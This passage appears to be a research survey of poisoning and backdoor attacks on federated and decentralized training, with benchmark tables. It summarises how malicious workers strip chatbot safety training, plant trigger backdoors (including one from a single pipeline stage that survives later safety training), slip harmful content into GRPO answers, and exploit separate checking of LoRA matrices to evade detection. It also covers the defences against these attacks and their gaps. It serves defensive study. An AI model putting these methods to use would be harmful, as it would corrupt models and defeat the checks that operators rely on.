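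Many experiments assume that the attacker controls 20% of the clients. With 100 clients, that is 20 machines. With a million phones, it is 200,000, which would cost $5 million at $25 each. If the server picks 50 phones per round, about ten in each round belong to the attacker. At the 0.01% ceiling, the attacker has 100 phones, and the server picks one of them in about one round out of 200.

The ceiling is harder to justify for smaller systems because the cost of hardware depends on the number of phones, not their share of the system. A hundred phones cost only $2,500, and enough phones to make up 1% of a system with 34,000 clients would cost $8,500. A percentage that seems right for a billion phones may therefore be far too low for a few thousand. Evasion and engineering cost money at any scale, but Shejwalkar and colleagues don't estimate those costs.

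### Tests with very few attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues ran earlier attacks and two stronger ones of their own. In their data poisoning attack, the attacker flips labels and varies the number of flipped examples, because flipping more examples produces a longer update. In their model poisoning attack, the attacker trains the model to increase its loss, then scales the update to the length that does the most damage under the server's aggregation rule.

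The table gives accuracy in % under plain averaging. FEMNIST consists of handwritten letters and digits sorted by writer.

| Data | Clients (picked per round) | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 (50) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (25) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 (25) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

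These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives different ones. In the results, model poisoning lowers accuracy on FEMNIST by about two percentage points rather than ten, and data poisoning by about five rather than two. On CIFAR-10, a share of 0.01% is a tenth of one client, so the simulation presumably reproduced only how often an attacker would appear.

A bigger problem is that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. Under averaging, their model poisoner multiplies its update by a huge number, such as 10²⁰, and they acknowledge that learning stops once the server picks one such client. On FEMNIST, the server would pick at least one in about nine out of ten runs of 500 rounds. The last column therefore mostly shows how far training got before the server first picked an attacker. An operator who keeps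 earlier versions of the model could restore one, but could not safely continue training with plain averaging.

The results for defended servers are more convincing. When the server limited the length of updates or used Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack with a realistic share of compromised clients lowered accuracy by more than one point. With 1% of clients compromised, the loss was still below one point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. Accuracy kept rising under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points under the length limit.

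They prefer limiting the length of each update because it takes little computation and doesn't reduce accuracy when there is no attacker. With 5,000 clients in a round, Multi-Krum compares about 12.5 million pairs of updates, while the length limit checks each update once. On CIFAR-10 data divided unequally among clients, with no attacker, the length limit and the trimmed mean matched averaging at 86.6% accuracy. The median reached 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. Even with 10% of clients compromised, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy on FEMNIST than the length limit did.

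An even simpler defense against data poisoning is to cap the number of examples each client trains on. The tests in the table gave each compromised client between 20,000 and 50,000 poisoned examples, while honest clients held about 20 on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. When the attacker had at most 1,000 times an honest client's data, the damage on both datasets was negligible with up to 1% of clients compromised, even under averaging. The operator's software could enforce the cap, since a data poisoner does not control the software.

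### Fake clients and small groups

Xie, Fang and Gong agree with Shejwalkar and colleagues that compromising a large share of genuine phones is too expensive, but their attack, PoisonedFL, needs only fake clients, which an attacker can run as Android emulators on a laptop. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that no clients are fake, arguing that an operator who admits millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning. Which group is right depends on whether a server can tell an emulator from a phone, and neither group tested this.

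Fake clients also have to be numerous. In the main PoisonedFL experiments, about 24 of the 144 clients in each round were fake, so the attacker could influence the model in every round. On CIFAR-10, 5% fake clients broke most defences, but in a system with a million phones that share would mean 50,000 emulators. An attacker who appears once in 200 rounds could hardly influence the model as steadily as PoisonedFL requires.

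In a group of ten hospitals, by contrast, one dishonest member is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical here too, because organizations sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution. They distinguish model poisoning from ordinary data breaches, in which intruders steal information quickly without changing the systems they enter. They give no experimental evidence for this argument, and it fits poorly with their description of federated learning as a way for "mutually untrusted" parties, such as competing banks, to cooperate.

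Attacks in which an organization's customers poison its data had negligible effect in tests with 50 organizations, a small share of malicious customers, and a server that averaged the organizations' updates. This held whether the malicious customers all belonged to a few organizations or were spread across all of them.

In a data-centre cluster with 50 workers, a single bad machine is 2% of the cluster and normally reports in every round, so the random selection that protects phone networks does not help. A hardware fault or software bug can also produce bad updates without an attacker with a budget. The ceilings for phones are therefore a poor guide to how much protection such a cluster needs.

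### Backdoors under random selection

Shejwalkar and colleagues limit their conclusion to untargeted attacks and note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences. A backdoor may need only one successful round. If a server picks 1,000 phones in each of 1,000 rounds, an attacker who controls 0.01% of a large population of phones gets about 100 chances to submit a poisoned update.

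Dao and colleagues tested backdoors with more attackers but realistic client selection. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and started the attacks after the model had converged. In one version, all the malicious clients took part in a single round and scaled up their updates. In the others, the server picked ten clients at random in each of 300 rounds, and any malicious clients among them trained on poisoned data. The trigger in those versions was either a fixed mark or one optimized by the A3FL or IBA attack. The table shows the backdoor's success rate (%), averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

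| Defence | Single round, scaled | Random rounds, fixed mark | Random rounds, A3FL | Random rounds, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 99.4 | 58.2 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Length limit | 0.0 | 48.9 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Median | 49.8 | 59.5 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 31.9 | 100 |

The length limit stops the scaled attack but does little against patient attackers who send updates of ordinary size. Krum stops the patient attackers but does little against the scaled attack, apparently because the scaled updates lie close to one another and so look like a consensus. IBA's 100% success rate overstates the effect of poisoning, since its trigger already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attackers sent any updates. That part of its success comes from a weakness that any image classifier may have.

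DBA's split trigger was less effective when clients were selected at random. It worked 37.8% of the time under averaging on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for an undivided trigger of the same size, and almost never on FEMNIST. The fragments reinforce each other only if the clients sending them participate at the same time. When Dao and colleagues restored the simultaneous participation DBA was designed for, its success rate and durability rose again.

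Ten malicious clients out of 100 is still a hundred times the maximum share that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoners. These results are therefore more relevant to a model trained by a consortium of organizations than to a keyboard model trained across users' phones.

### A common test for 15 attacks

Researchers usually test a new attack against a few defences, under conditions they choose themselves. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in a common framework. The tests covered 2,040 combinations, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, IID and non-IID data, and clients that take either one or several training steps per round. Every client took part in every round, so the benchmark resembles a small group of organizations or a cluster more than a network of phones.

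The next table shows the model's accuracy (%), averaged over the defences, when clients took one step per round. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | MNIST, IID | MNIST, unequal | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 93.7 | 74.7 | 63.0 |
| Random noise | 58.0 | 66.2 | 52.1 | 42.8 |
| Reversed updates | 51.5 | 42.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 88.7 | 31.6 | 74.4 | 57.7 |
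| Inner product manipulation | 67.3 | 42.1 | 69.5 | 55.3 |
| Fang and colleagues (Krum version) | 67.6 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 29.1 |
| Min-Max | 87.2 | 27.6 | 67.1 | 49.9 |
| Min-Sum | 87.9 | 26.0 | 66.8 | 50.6 |
| Copying one honest client | 95.9 | 91.2 | 67.5 | 56.5 |

On MNIST, the ranking of attacks nearly reversed when clients' data was non-IID. Min-Sum, Min-Max and *A Little Is Enough* were among the weakest attacks on IID data but became the three strongest, while random noise dropped from second place to seventh. Min-Max and Min-Sum limit how far malicious updates can be from honest ones based on how far the honest updates are from each other, so they can deviate further when honest updates vary more. The ranking changed much less on CIFAR-10, where random noise, reversed updates and the attack by Fang and colleagues did the most damage with both kinds of data.

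When Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the *A Little Is Enough* attack on IID CIFAR-10, it had almost no effect, although Baruch and colleagues had reported large losses there. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shift z, which was too small when calculated with the original formula. The original experiments had used larger values than the formula gives, so the two results are compatible.

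The strong average results for random noise and reversed updates may overstate how well these attacks would work in practice. Averaging over 17 defences favours attacks that do severe damage under weak defences, and these two crude attacks work best against defences that use no robust statistics. A real server runs one defence, and its operator can choose one that resists crude attacks.

BadNets, the simplest of the targeted attacks, was also the most effective. Every attacker adds the same visible mark to its pictures and changes their labels. The resulting backdoor worked about 74% of the time on average on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Neurotoxin averaged 52% on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10, and the alternating attack by Bhagoji and colleagues averaged 43% and 5%. These last two attacks have settings that need tuning for each dataset and training method, and a common benchmark does not include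 that tuning.

### Which defences held up?

The ranking of defences depended on the attacker's goal. The figures below are percentages, averaged over both kinds of data and both training methods.

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks: MNIST / CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks: MNIST / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 62.4 / 57.2 | 76.7 / 57.9 |
| Length limit | 77.9 / 65.4 | 75.6 / 54.5 |
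| Trimmed mean | 59.1 / 61.8 | 69.2 / 62.2 |
| Median | 72.5 / 68.8 | 42.4 / 54.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 / 64.6 | 32.5 / 8.6 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 83.3 / 69.8 | 53.2 / 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 / 67.4 | 22.2 / 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 / 72.0 | 18.8 / 46.3 |

The length limit helped against untargeted attacks, but left the model far below its normal accuracy and hardly affected backdoors. The benchmark had at most 50 clients, so even one attacker made up at least 2% of them. The claim that a length limit is enough therefore depends on the very small shares of attackers that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume.

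On unequal data, FLTrust was the only defence that kept average accuracy near 80% under untargeted attacks. Accuracy was about 66% with divide-and-conquer and the length limit. FLTrust needs clean data on the server, which Dao and colleagues reject as contrary to the purpose of federated learning. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues raised the attackers' share from 10% to 48% in a separate test on MNIST, accuracy fell by about one point under FLTrust and divide-and-conquer, 20 under FLAME and 35 under Krum. But divide-and-conquer took 735 times as long as averaging, while the median, Krum and Bulyan took 15 to 53 times as long.

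The two benchmarks disagree about FLAME. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found it among the best defences against backdoors, but Dao and colleagues found that it caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates when the backdoor used a fixed mark, and that the backdoor worked 84.2% of the time. Dao and colleagues had attackers join at random after the model had converged, whereas every client took part in every round of the other benchmark. FLAME groups similar updates, so it may well do better when several attackers are always present.

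Researchers also disagree on how differences between clients' data affect backdoors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues saw no clear trend. Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, found that backdoors worked less often and less predictably when each client's data covered fewer classes. They explain that a client with few classes learns its own data so thoroughly that the trigger gets lost. The effect depended heavily on which data the attackers held, sometimes more than on the number of attackers. Attackers could recover much of their success by poisoning only the last few batches of their local training, or by making their mix of classes resemble the overall mix. Skewed data also made honest clients harder to tell from attackers.

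### What the experiments leave out

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, compared attacks under idealized and more practical conditions, using images, text and tables. In the practical setting, between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious, clients were selected at random, attackers did not scale their updates, and devices and connections varied in quality. Several attacks that had looked strong became ineffective or visibly harmed the model's performance on its ordinary task, and results varied more between datasets. The server used plain averaging with no defence, so the practical conditions themselves weakened the attacks.

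Plain averaging is a realistic setting for testing attacks. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, 11 listed no protection against poisoning, and the other three offered Krum, sometimes with Bulyan and other rules. Five of the nine industrial platforms also lacked secure aggregation, so their servers could more easily spot scaled-up updates.

Many experiments fix the number of attackers in each round. If the server instead picks ten of 100 clients at random, about 70 of the 100 would have to be malicious for a 99% chance of picking at least four attackers. Chen and colleagues also put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but that is the chance of one particular client being picked five times in a row. If ten of the 100 clients collude, there is about a 13% chance that each of five consecutive rounds includes at least one of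 them.

An attacker that needs to see the honest updates, even if it can intercept them, has to wait for the slowest honest client and may then miss the server's deadline. Heavy computation adds to the delay. In the test by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the attack by Fang and colleagues took 97 times as long as honest training, although honest clients took only one step each. An attacker with a powerful computer could shorten the delay.

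Experiments often give the defender unrealistic knowledge too. Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, and it caught more than 80% of them. If ten of 100 clients are attackers and the server picks ten clients at random each round, about 33% of rounds include no attackers, 41% include one, and 6% include three or more. A server that always assumed one attacker would therefore be wrong in about 59% of rounds.

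The data were also chosen for convenience and are not typical of deployed systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues used public images and shopping records because the data in deployed systems are proprietary. They obtained 34,000 FEMNIST clients by splitting each of 3,400 writers' work into ten parts, leaving about 20 images per client. The benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the attacks ranked differently even between those two.

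Mistakes in research code are another reason to doubt that the attacks work as well as reported. According to Dao and colleagues, most backdoor attacks add the trigger after the software has preprocessed the picture, whereas a real attacker has to put it in the original picture. The code for one attack, 3DFed, also miscalculated distances in a defence the attack was said to defeat, making that defence look weaker than it was.

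Whether a defence appears to work can depend on when the attack's success is measured. Against a defence that tries to reverse malicious updates, the fixed-mark backdoor of Dao and colleagues peaked at 100% success but averaged only 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, so the defence looks broken if only the peak is reported and effective if only the average is. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the mean and variation of the success rate over the last tenth of training. This is fairer to the defence, but an attacker who can see the model could still use the backdoor at its peak.

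All these results come from simulations. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite mass password thefts and Facebook's removal of 5.4 billion fake accounts, but no case of someone poisoning a deployed federated model. Even if no such case were known, that would be weak evidence of safety, because successful poisoning can go unnoticed.

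## Do the attacks carry over to language models trained across many machines?

Most of the experiments described so far used models small enough for every worker to hold a full copy, but large language models often do not fit on one machine. There are two ways to divide training among workers. In data parallelism, every worker has the whole model and computes an update from its own data. Krum, the median and the attacks on them assume this arrangement. In pipeline parallelism, each worker holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The first stage processes a batch of text, and each stage passes its output, called activations, to the next until the last stage computes the loss. Gradients then travel back through the stages so that each worker can update its layers.

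*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) called pipeline parallelism the main technique for training on machines owned by many contributors, and noted that research on its reliability had dealt only with machine failures. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes such training as well established and refers to a public run. These papers call this training "decentralized" because no single organization owns the machines, although some of the systems have a central coordinator.

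### Fine-tuning with a central server

Data parallelism remains practical for fine-tuning because workers can leave most of the model unchanged. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each worker freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, A and B, and the model then uses W + AB. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with 6.7 billion parameters this way, training only about 17 million. In federated fine-tuning, a server averages the workers' adapters in every round. The threat model is still an honest central server and a minority of bad workers, but attacks can now do a new kind of damage by undoing a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests.

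*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind. The malicious workers replaced their data with examples of harmful behaviour, which a program can generate, and then trained as instructed. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B by having another language model judge its answers to harmful requests. The share of safe answers was 75.8% with no malicious workers, 20.8% when 20% of the workers were malicious, and 7.7% when 50% were. The model's score for ordinary conversation did not fall in this test, so an operator who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

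Robust rules barely helped. The table gives the share of safe answers with 30% malicious workers.

| Defence | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Averaging | 14.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 16.9 |
| FLAME | 18.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6 |
| Safe-FedLLM (best version) | 77.1 |

Safe-FedLLM detects malicious updates with a linear classifier, using only changes to the adapter in the model's first layer. The 2024 paper had argued that a server can hardly tell malicious updates from honest ones. The classifier can do so only because Tao and colleagues trained it beforehand on labelled examples of both, so an attack unlike those examples might get past it.

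Chen and colleagues found that workers with a shared backdoor goal send updates that agree closely, while honest workers' updates are scattered. This may be why older rules fail, since Krum, for example, favours updates that are close to each other. The FedGraph defence instead links workers whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each worker by its position in the resulting network, and drops those whose position differs from the majority's. In tests with ten workers, up to four of them malicious, one backdoor made Llama 2 give negative answers when a trigger appeared. It worked 70.7% of the time under averaging, 77% under FLAME and never under FedGraph.

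Some of these backdoors barely depended on their triggers. In one test meant to make Llama 2 obey harmful requests after a trigger, it obeyed 48% of them with the trigger and 44% without, so the attack had mostly just removed the model's safety training. The paper's abstract reports success rates consistently below 10% under FedGraph, but the results include 21% for one attack of this type. For attacks on sentiment classification, the success rate under FedGraph stayed around 40%, about the same as without a trigger.

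LoRA also gives attackers a new way to avoid detection. Many systems have the server check and average the A and B matrices separately, although only their product changes the model. Suppose each matrix is a single number and honest workers send the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose products are both 1. An attacker can send (1, −1), whose product is −1, even though both numbers also occur in honest pairs. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, built an attack on this principle that made several language models less accurate while their answers stayed fluent. They call the weakness structural but acknowledge that a server could examine the product. Designers usually avoid this to keep the system simple and scalable.

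All these results assume an honest server. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the server itself plants the backdoor. It has no training data, so it reconstructs some from the gradients that workers send and uses other language models to turn the reconstructed data into poisoned examples. A robust aggregation rule doesn't protect against this or any other compromised server.

### Extracting another worker's secrets

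A malicious worker can also use the shared model to steal data. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026), the server is honest and averages the updates, and one worker in ten is malicious. The attacker aims to make the model reveal another worker's private records, rather than to lower its accuracy or plant a behaviour.

The attacker knows what kind of record to look for, such as a form with a Social Security number, but not the number itself. It trains its copy of the model to treat other numbers in that field as unlikely, while the honest worker's training on the real form makes the true number likely. The averaged model therefore gives the true number a much higher probability than the alternatives, and the attacker can obtain it by querying the finished model.

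Al Mamun and colleagues planted 100 invented secrets in honest workers' data and counted how many the model would produce more than half the time when given the right context. The attack raised the count from 0 to 83 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Across nine models, the count was 83 to 100 with the attack and at most 7 without it. Average scores on standard benchmarks fell by less than one percentage point for eight of the models, but by almost four for Llama 3.2 1B.

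The set-up favoured memorization because each worker went through its data 800 times (ten times per round for 80 rounds), far more than is usual in fine-tuning. Models trained for just as long without an attacker revealed few secrets, so the attack clearly had an effect, but its strength in a shorter training run is uncertain.

In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, Multi-Krum let the malicious update through even when it kept only three of the ten updates. AlignIns, a defence that checks how closely each update's direction matches the others, caught the attacker without rejecting anyone else. Differentially private training also stopped the model from producing the secret. Al Mamun and colleagues say they could still recover it by comparing the model's loss on many candidate numbers, but the true number ranked first only when the noise was so weak that the formal privacy guarantee was void.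 With the strongest noise they tried, it was among the top 100 candidates. This test involved one secret and a model trained at a single site.

### When each worker holds only some layers

In a pipeline, a bad worker's message goes straight to another worker, which computes with it. Suppose the second of two stages multiplies its input by its only parameter, w = 1, and should output 4. It trains on squared error with a learning rate of 0.05. If the first stage correctly sends 2, the second stage outputs 2 and moves w to 1.4, closer to the correct value of 2. If a malicious first stage sends −2 instead, the second stage outputs −2 and moves w to −0.2. The second worker has followed its instructions, but its output and update are both wrong, so anyone who inspected only those would blame it.

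Robust aggregation rules cannot prevent this because they choose among several proposals for the same update. Different stages hold different layers, so their messages are not comparable. Even if a system runs several copies of each stage, every copy processes different text, so honest activations also differ. The system does not average activations either, so there is no averaging step to replace with a median. It does average the parameter gradients from copies of the same stage, and rules such as Krum can protect that step.

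*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) examines what attackers can do between stages and how to stop them. No parameter server in the system receives complete updates, but all messages between stages pass through trusted machines called verifiers, which a coordinator controls. The paper assumes that fewer than half of the workers at any stage are malicious, that all workers in the first and last stages are honest, and that every worker is honest for an initial period.

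The main experiments trained a Llama 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, arranged as 16 stages with eight copies each. Two of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. Active attackers corrupted either the activations going forward or the gradients coming back. The table shows the loss on held-out text after 5,000 steps, first without and then with verification. The loss without an attack was 3.82.

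| What the attackers sent | Activations: without / with | Gradients: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.76 / 3.81 | 3.94 / 3.83 |
| Random values | 7.78 / 3.83 | 9.60 / 3.82 |
| The true values with reversed sign | 4.11 / 3.82 | 3.89 / 3.89 |
| The true values with 10% of signs flipped | 4.62 / 3.82 | 3.99 / 3.98 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 / 3.84 | 10.16 / 3.83 |
| Noise within the normal range | 7.68 / 3.83 | 4.18 / 3.94 |

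A loss of 3.82 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 46. At a loss of 7.68, the probability is about 1 in 2,200. A loss of 11.76 is what a model would get by guessing evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, so a few workers sending zeros erased what the model had learned.

The attack in the last row adapts *A Little Is Enough* to the pipeline. It did great damage when it corrupted activations but much less when it corrupted gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues explain that activations have much larger values than gradients, and that corrupting them affects every later stage in the forward pass and then every stage in the backward pass.

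### How SENTINEL checks a stage

The verifiers have little to compare within one step, so they rely on earlier steps. For each stage, they keep a running average of what the workers send, using the momentum formula that Karimireddy and colleagues had honest workers apply to their own gradients. At each step, the new running average gives the old one a weight of 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, and gives the remaining weight to the current average over the copies of that stage.

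The verifier measures each new message's distance from the running average in four ways, one of which is the share of entries whose signs differ. It flags a message if any of the four distances is unusual compared with those of recent honest messages. For instance, suppose the median distance is 1.0 and the middle half of the distances lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a range of 0.2. The usual limit is 1.5 times that range on either side of the median, so the verifier flags anything below 0.7 or above 1.3. It adjusts the limit during training to keep false alarms rare. A worker is banned after five violations, or after one if it is extreme, and can clear a violation by behaving well for 100 steps.

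The verifier warns later verifiers that the batch is tainted so that they don't blame honest workers further along. During the backward pass, it sends the affected workers the running average of the gradients instead of the real ones, so they can continue training.

The defense needs the history that the running average provides. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared messages only with the current average, 77% of the workers they flagged under one attack were honest, and the loss rose to 6.25. With the running average, they caught every attacker and flagged no honest workers. Having a second worker repeat every computation also catches all attackers, but it halves the speed of training.

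SENTINEL missed all the attackers who reversed or flipped the signs of gradients, as the unchanged losses in the table suggest. Dolatabadi and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that attackers who stay below a fixed limit can disrupt training only in proportion to that limit. These attacks did indeed do little damage compared with the others, but a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.98 still means a noticeably worse model.

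The requirement of an honest majority at every stage is also harder to meet when attackers are placed at random. The experiments placed exactly two attackers among the eight workers of a stage. If 32 attackers were placed at random among 128 workers, the chance that at least one of the 16 stages had four or more, and so lacked an honest majority, would be over 80%. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many randomly placed attackers a system can tolerate, but for 16 stages of eight workers it does not guarantee that the system can tolerate any at a 95% confidence level. Having more workers at each stage would reduce the risk.

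The researchers also tested SENTINEL in SWARM, an existing system for training over the internet in which coordinating machines send each batch to any free worker at the next stage. The run used 128 cloud instances in different places, which the provider could withdraw at any time, and 32 coordinating machines that also served as verifiers. Except at the first stage and the last two, three of every eight workers were malicious, and they used a mixture of attacks. The attacks disrupted training without verification, but the loss continued to fall normally when verification was used. This is a realistic test of the software and the network, though the researchers wrote the attackers' behaviour themselves.

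### A backdoor from one stage

SENTINEL is designed to detect workers who disrupt training, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats it does not address. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) presented what they describe as the first backdoor attack on a pipeline. The attacker holds one middle stage, so it sees neither the training text nor the model's answers and cannot poison the data. Their system has no parameter server, and only one worker holds each stage.

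Before the joint training, the attacker takes the public base model and works out how the layers it will train would have to change for the model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger word appears. During the joint training, it adds this change to its layers a little at a time. As in model replacement, the attacker prepares a backdoored model in advance, but it does not have to scale up the change to survive averaging, because nobody else has a copy of its layers.

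Ersoy and colleagues tested this attack on Llama 3.2 1B, which was split into four stages and fine-tuned on conversations about finance. When harmful requests included the trigger, the finished model answered 94% of them, compared with about 20% for a model fine-tuned without an attacker. The attack hardly changed the loss on the finance data, so the usual signs of a poisoned run were missing.

They then trained the finished model to refuse harmful requests, but the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of these requests. The same training removed the backdoor when the attacker had instead added the whole change at the start.

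A backdoor planted through data alone can be more fragile. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models at a single site. They found that later training on clean human preferences reduced such a backdoor's success to almost zero, unless someone had poisoned the preference data too. But the two studies used different models and different kinds of safety training, so they do not show that controlling a stage makes a backdoor more durable.

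The pipeline attacker must know the base model and which layers it will hold. Ersoy and colleagues consider the first assumption unavoidable in open training, and an attacker that doesn't know its layers in advance can prepare a change for every possible stage. A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes from one small model with a single copy of each stage. If seven honest workers held the same layers as the attacker, averaging their gradients or parameters with the attacker's might dilute the change.

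### Without a central server

When workers exchange models directly, a backdoor can spread from one to the next. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) connected 16 workers in a network, where each averaged its adapter with its neighbours'. A single attacker planted a trigger that made the model refuse ordinary requests. Little happened in the first 12 rounds, but by the end the worst-affected honest worker refused up to 78% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 5% without an attacker.

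In this network no one sees all the updates, which weakens defences that compare them. AlignIns had caught the data thief among ten workers with a central server, but here it rejected over a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. Biswas and colleagues instead had workers test how each neighbour's adapter responds to prompts and pool the results. This cut the backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, provided most workers in every neighbourhood were honest.

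Reinforcement learning can do without exchanging parameters or gradients at all. In a method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not. The model then learns from each answer i in proportion to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four of 12 answers are correct, each of them scores about +1.41 and the others about −0.71. Several workers can share the job by sending each other their answers as plain text, and each then updates its own model.

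The attack in *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) exploits training that gives every word of an answer the same score. If a correct answer also contains something harmful, honest workers learn both. The system has no central server, and the attacker sends text instead of an update. The honest workers compute the harmful gradients themselves, so the attack resembles data poisoning that reaches every worker at once.

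After about 40 rounds with one malicious worker among four, the honest workers' models, which had 1.5 billion parameters, began almost all their answers to maths questions with an irrelevant phrase. Another attack made them say that 2 and 2 make 5 in around 90% of the relevant cases. A third made more than half of their solutions to programming tasks load a software library that an attacker might control. A fourth more than doubled the length of their answers, which would make the models more expensive to run.

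The share of attackers needed depends on whether all workers answer the same questions. If they do, the attacker's answers compete with honest ones, and the attack fails when the attacker's share is very low. If each worker picks its own questions, the attacker writes every answer to the questions it picks, and reducing the attacker's share made little difference to the attack's success.

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. When all workers have the same model, each can check whether every word in an answer is among the model's 50 most likely words at that point. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the suspicious library, but not the false sum, because "5" was likely enough to pass. In the second defence, another language model judges every answer. This also stopped the phrase and the library, and honest workers unlearned the false sum after about 50 rounds. In a separate check,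 however, the judge rejected about a quarter of the good answers from honest workers. Neither defence stopped the long answers, which were correct and came from the model itself. None of the attackers tried to fool the judge.
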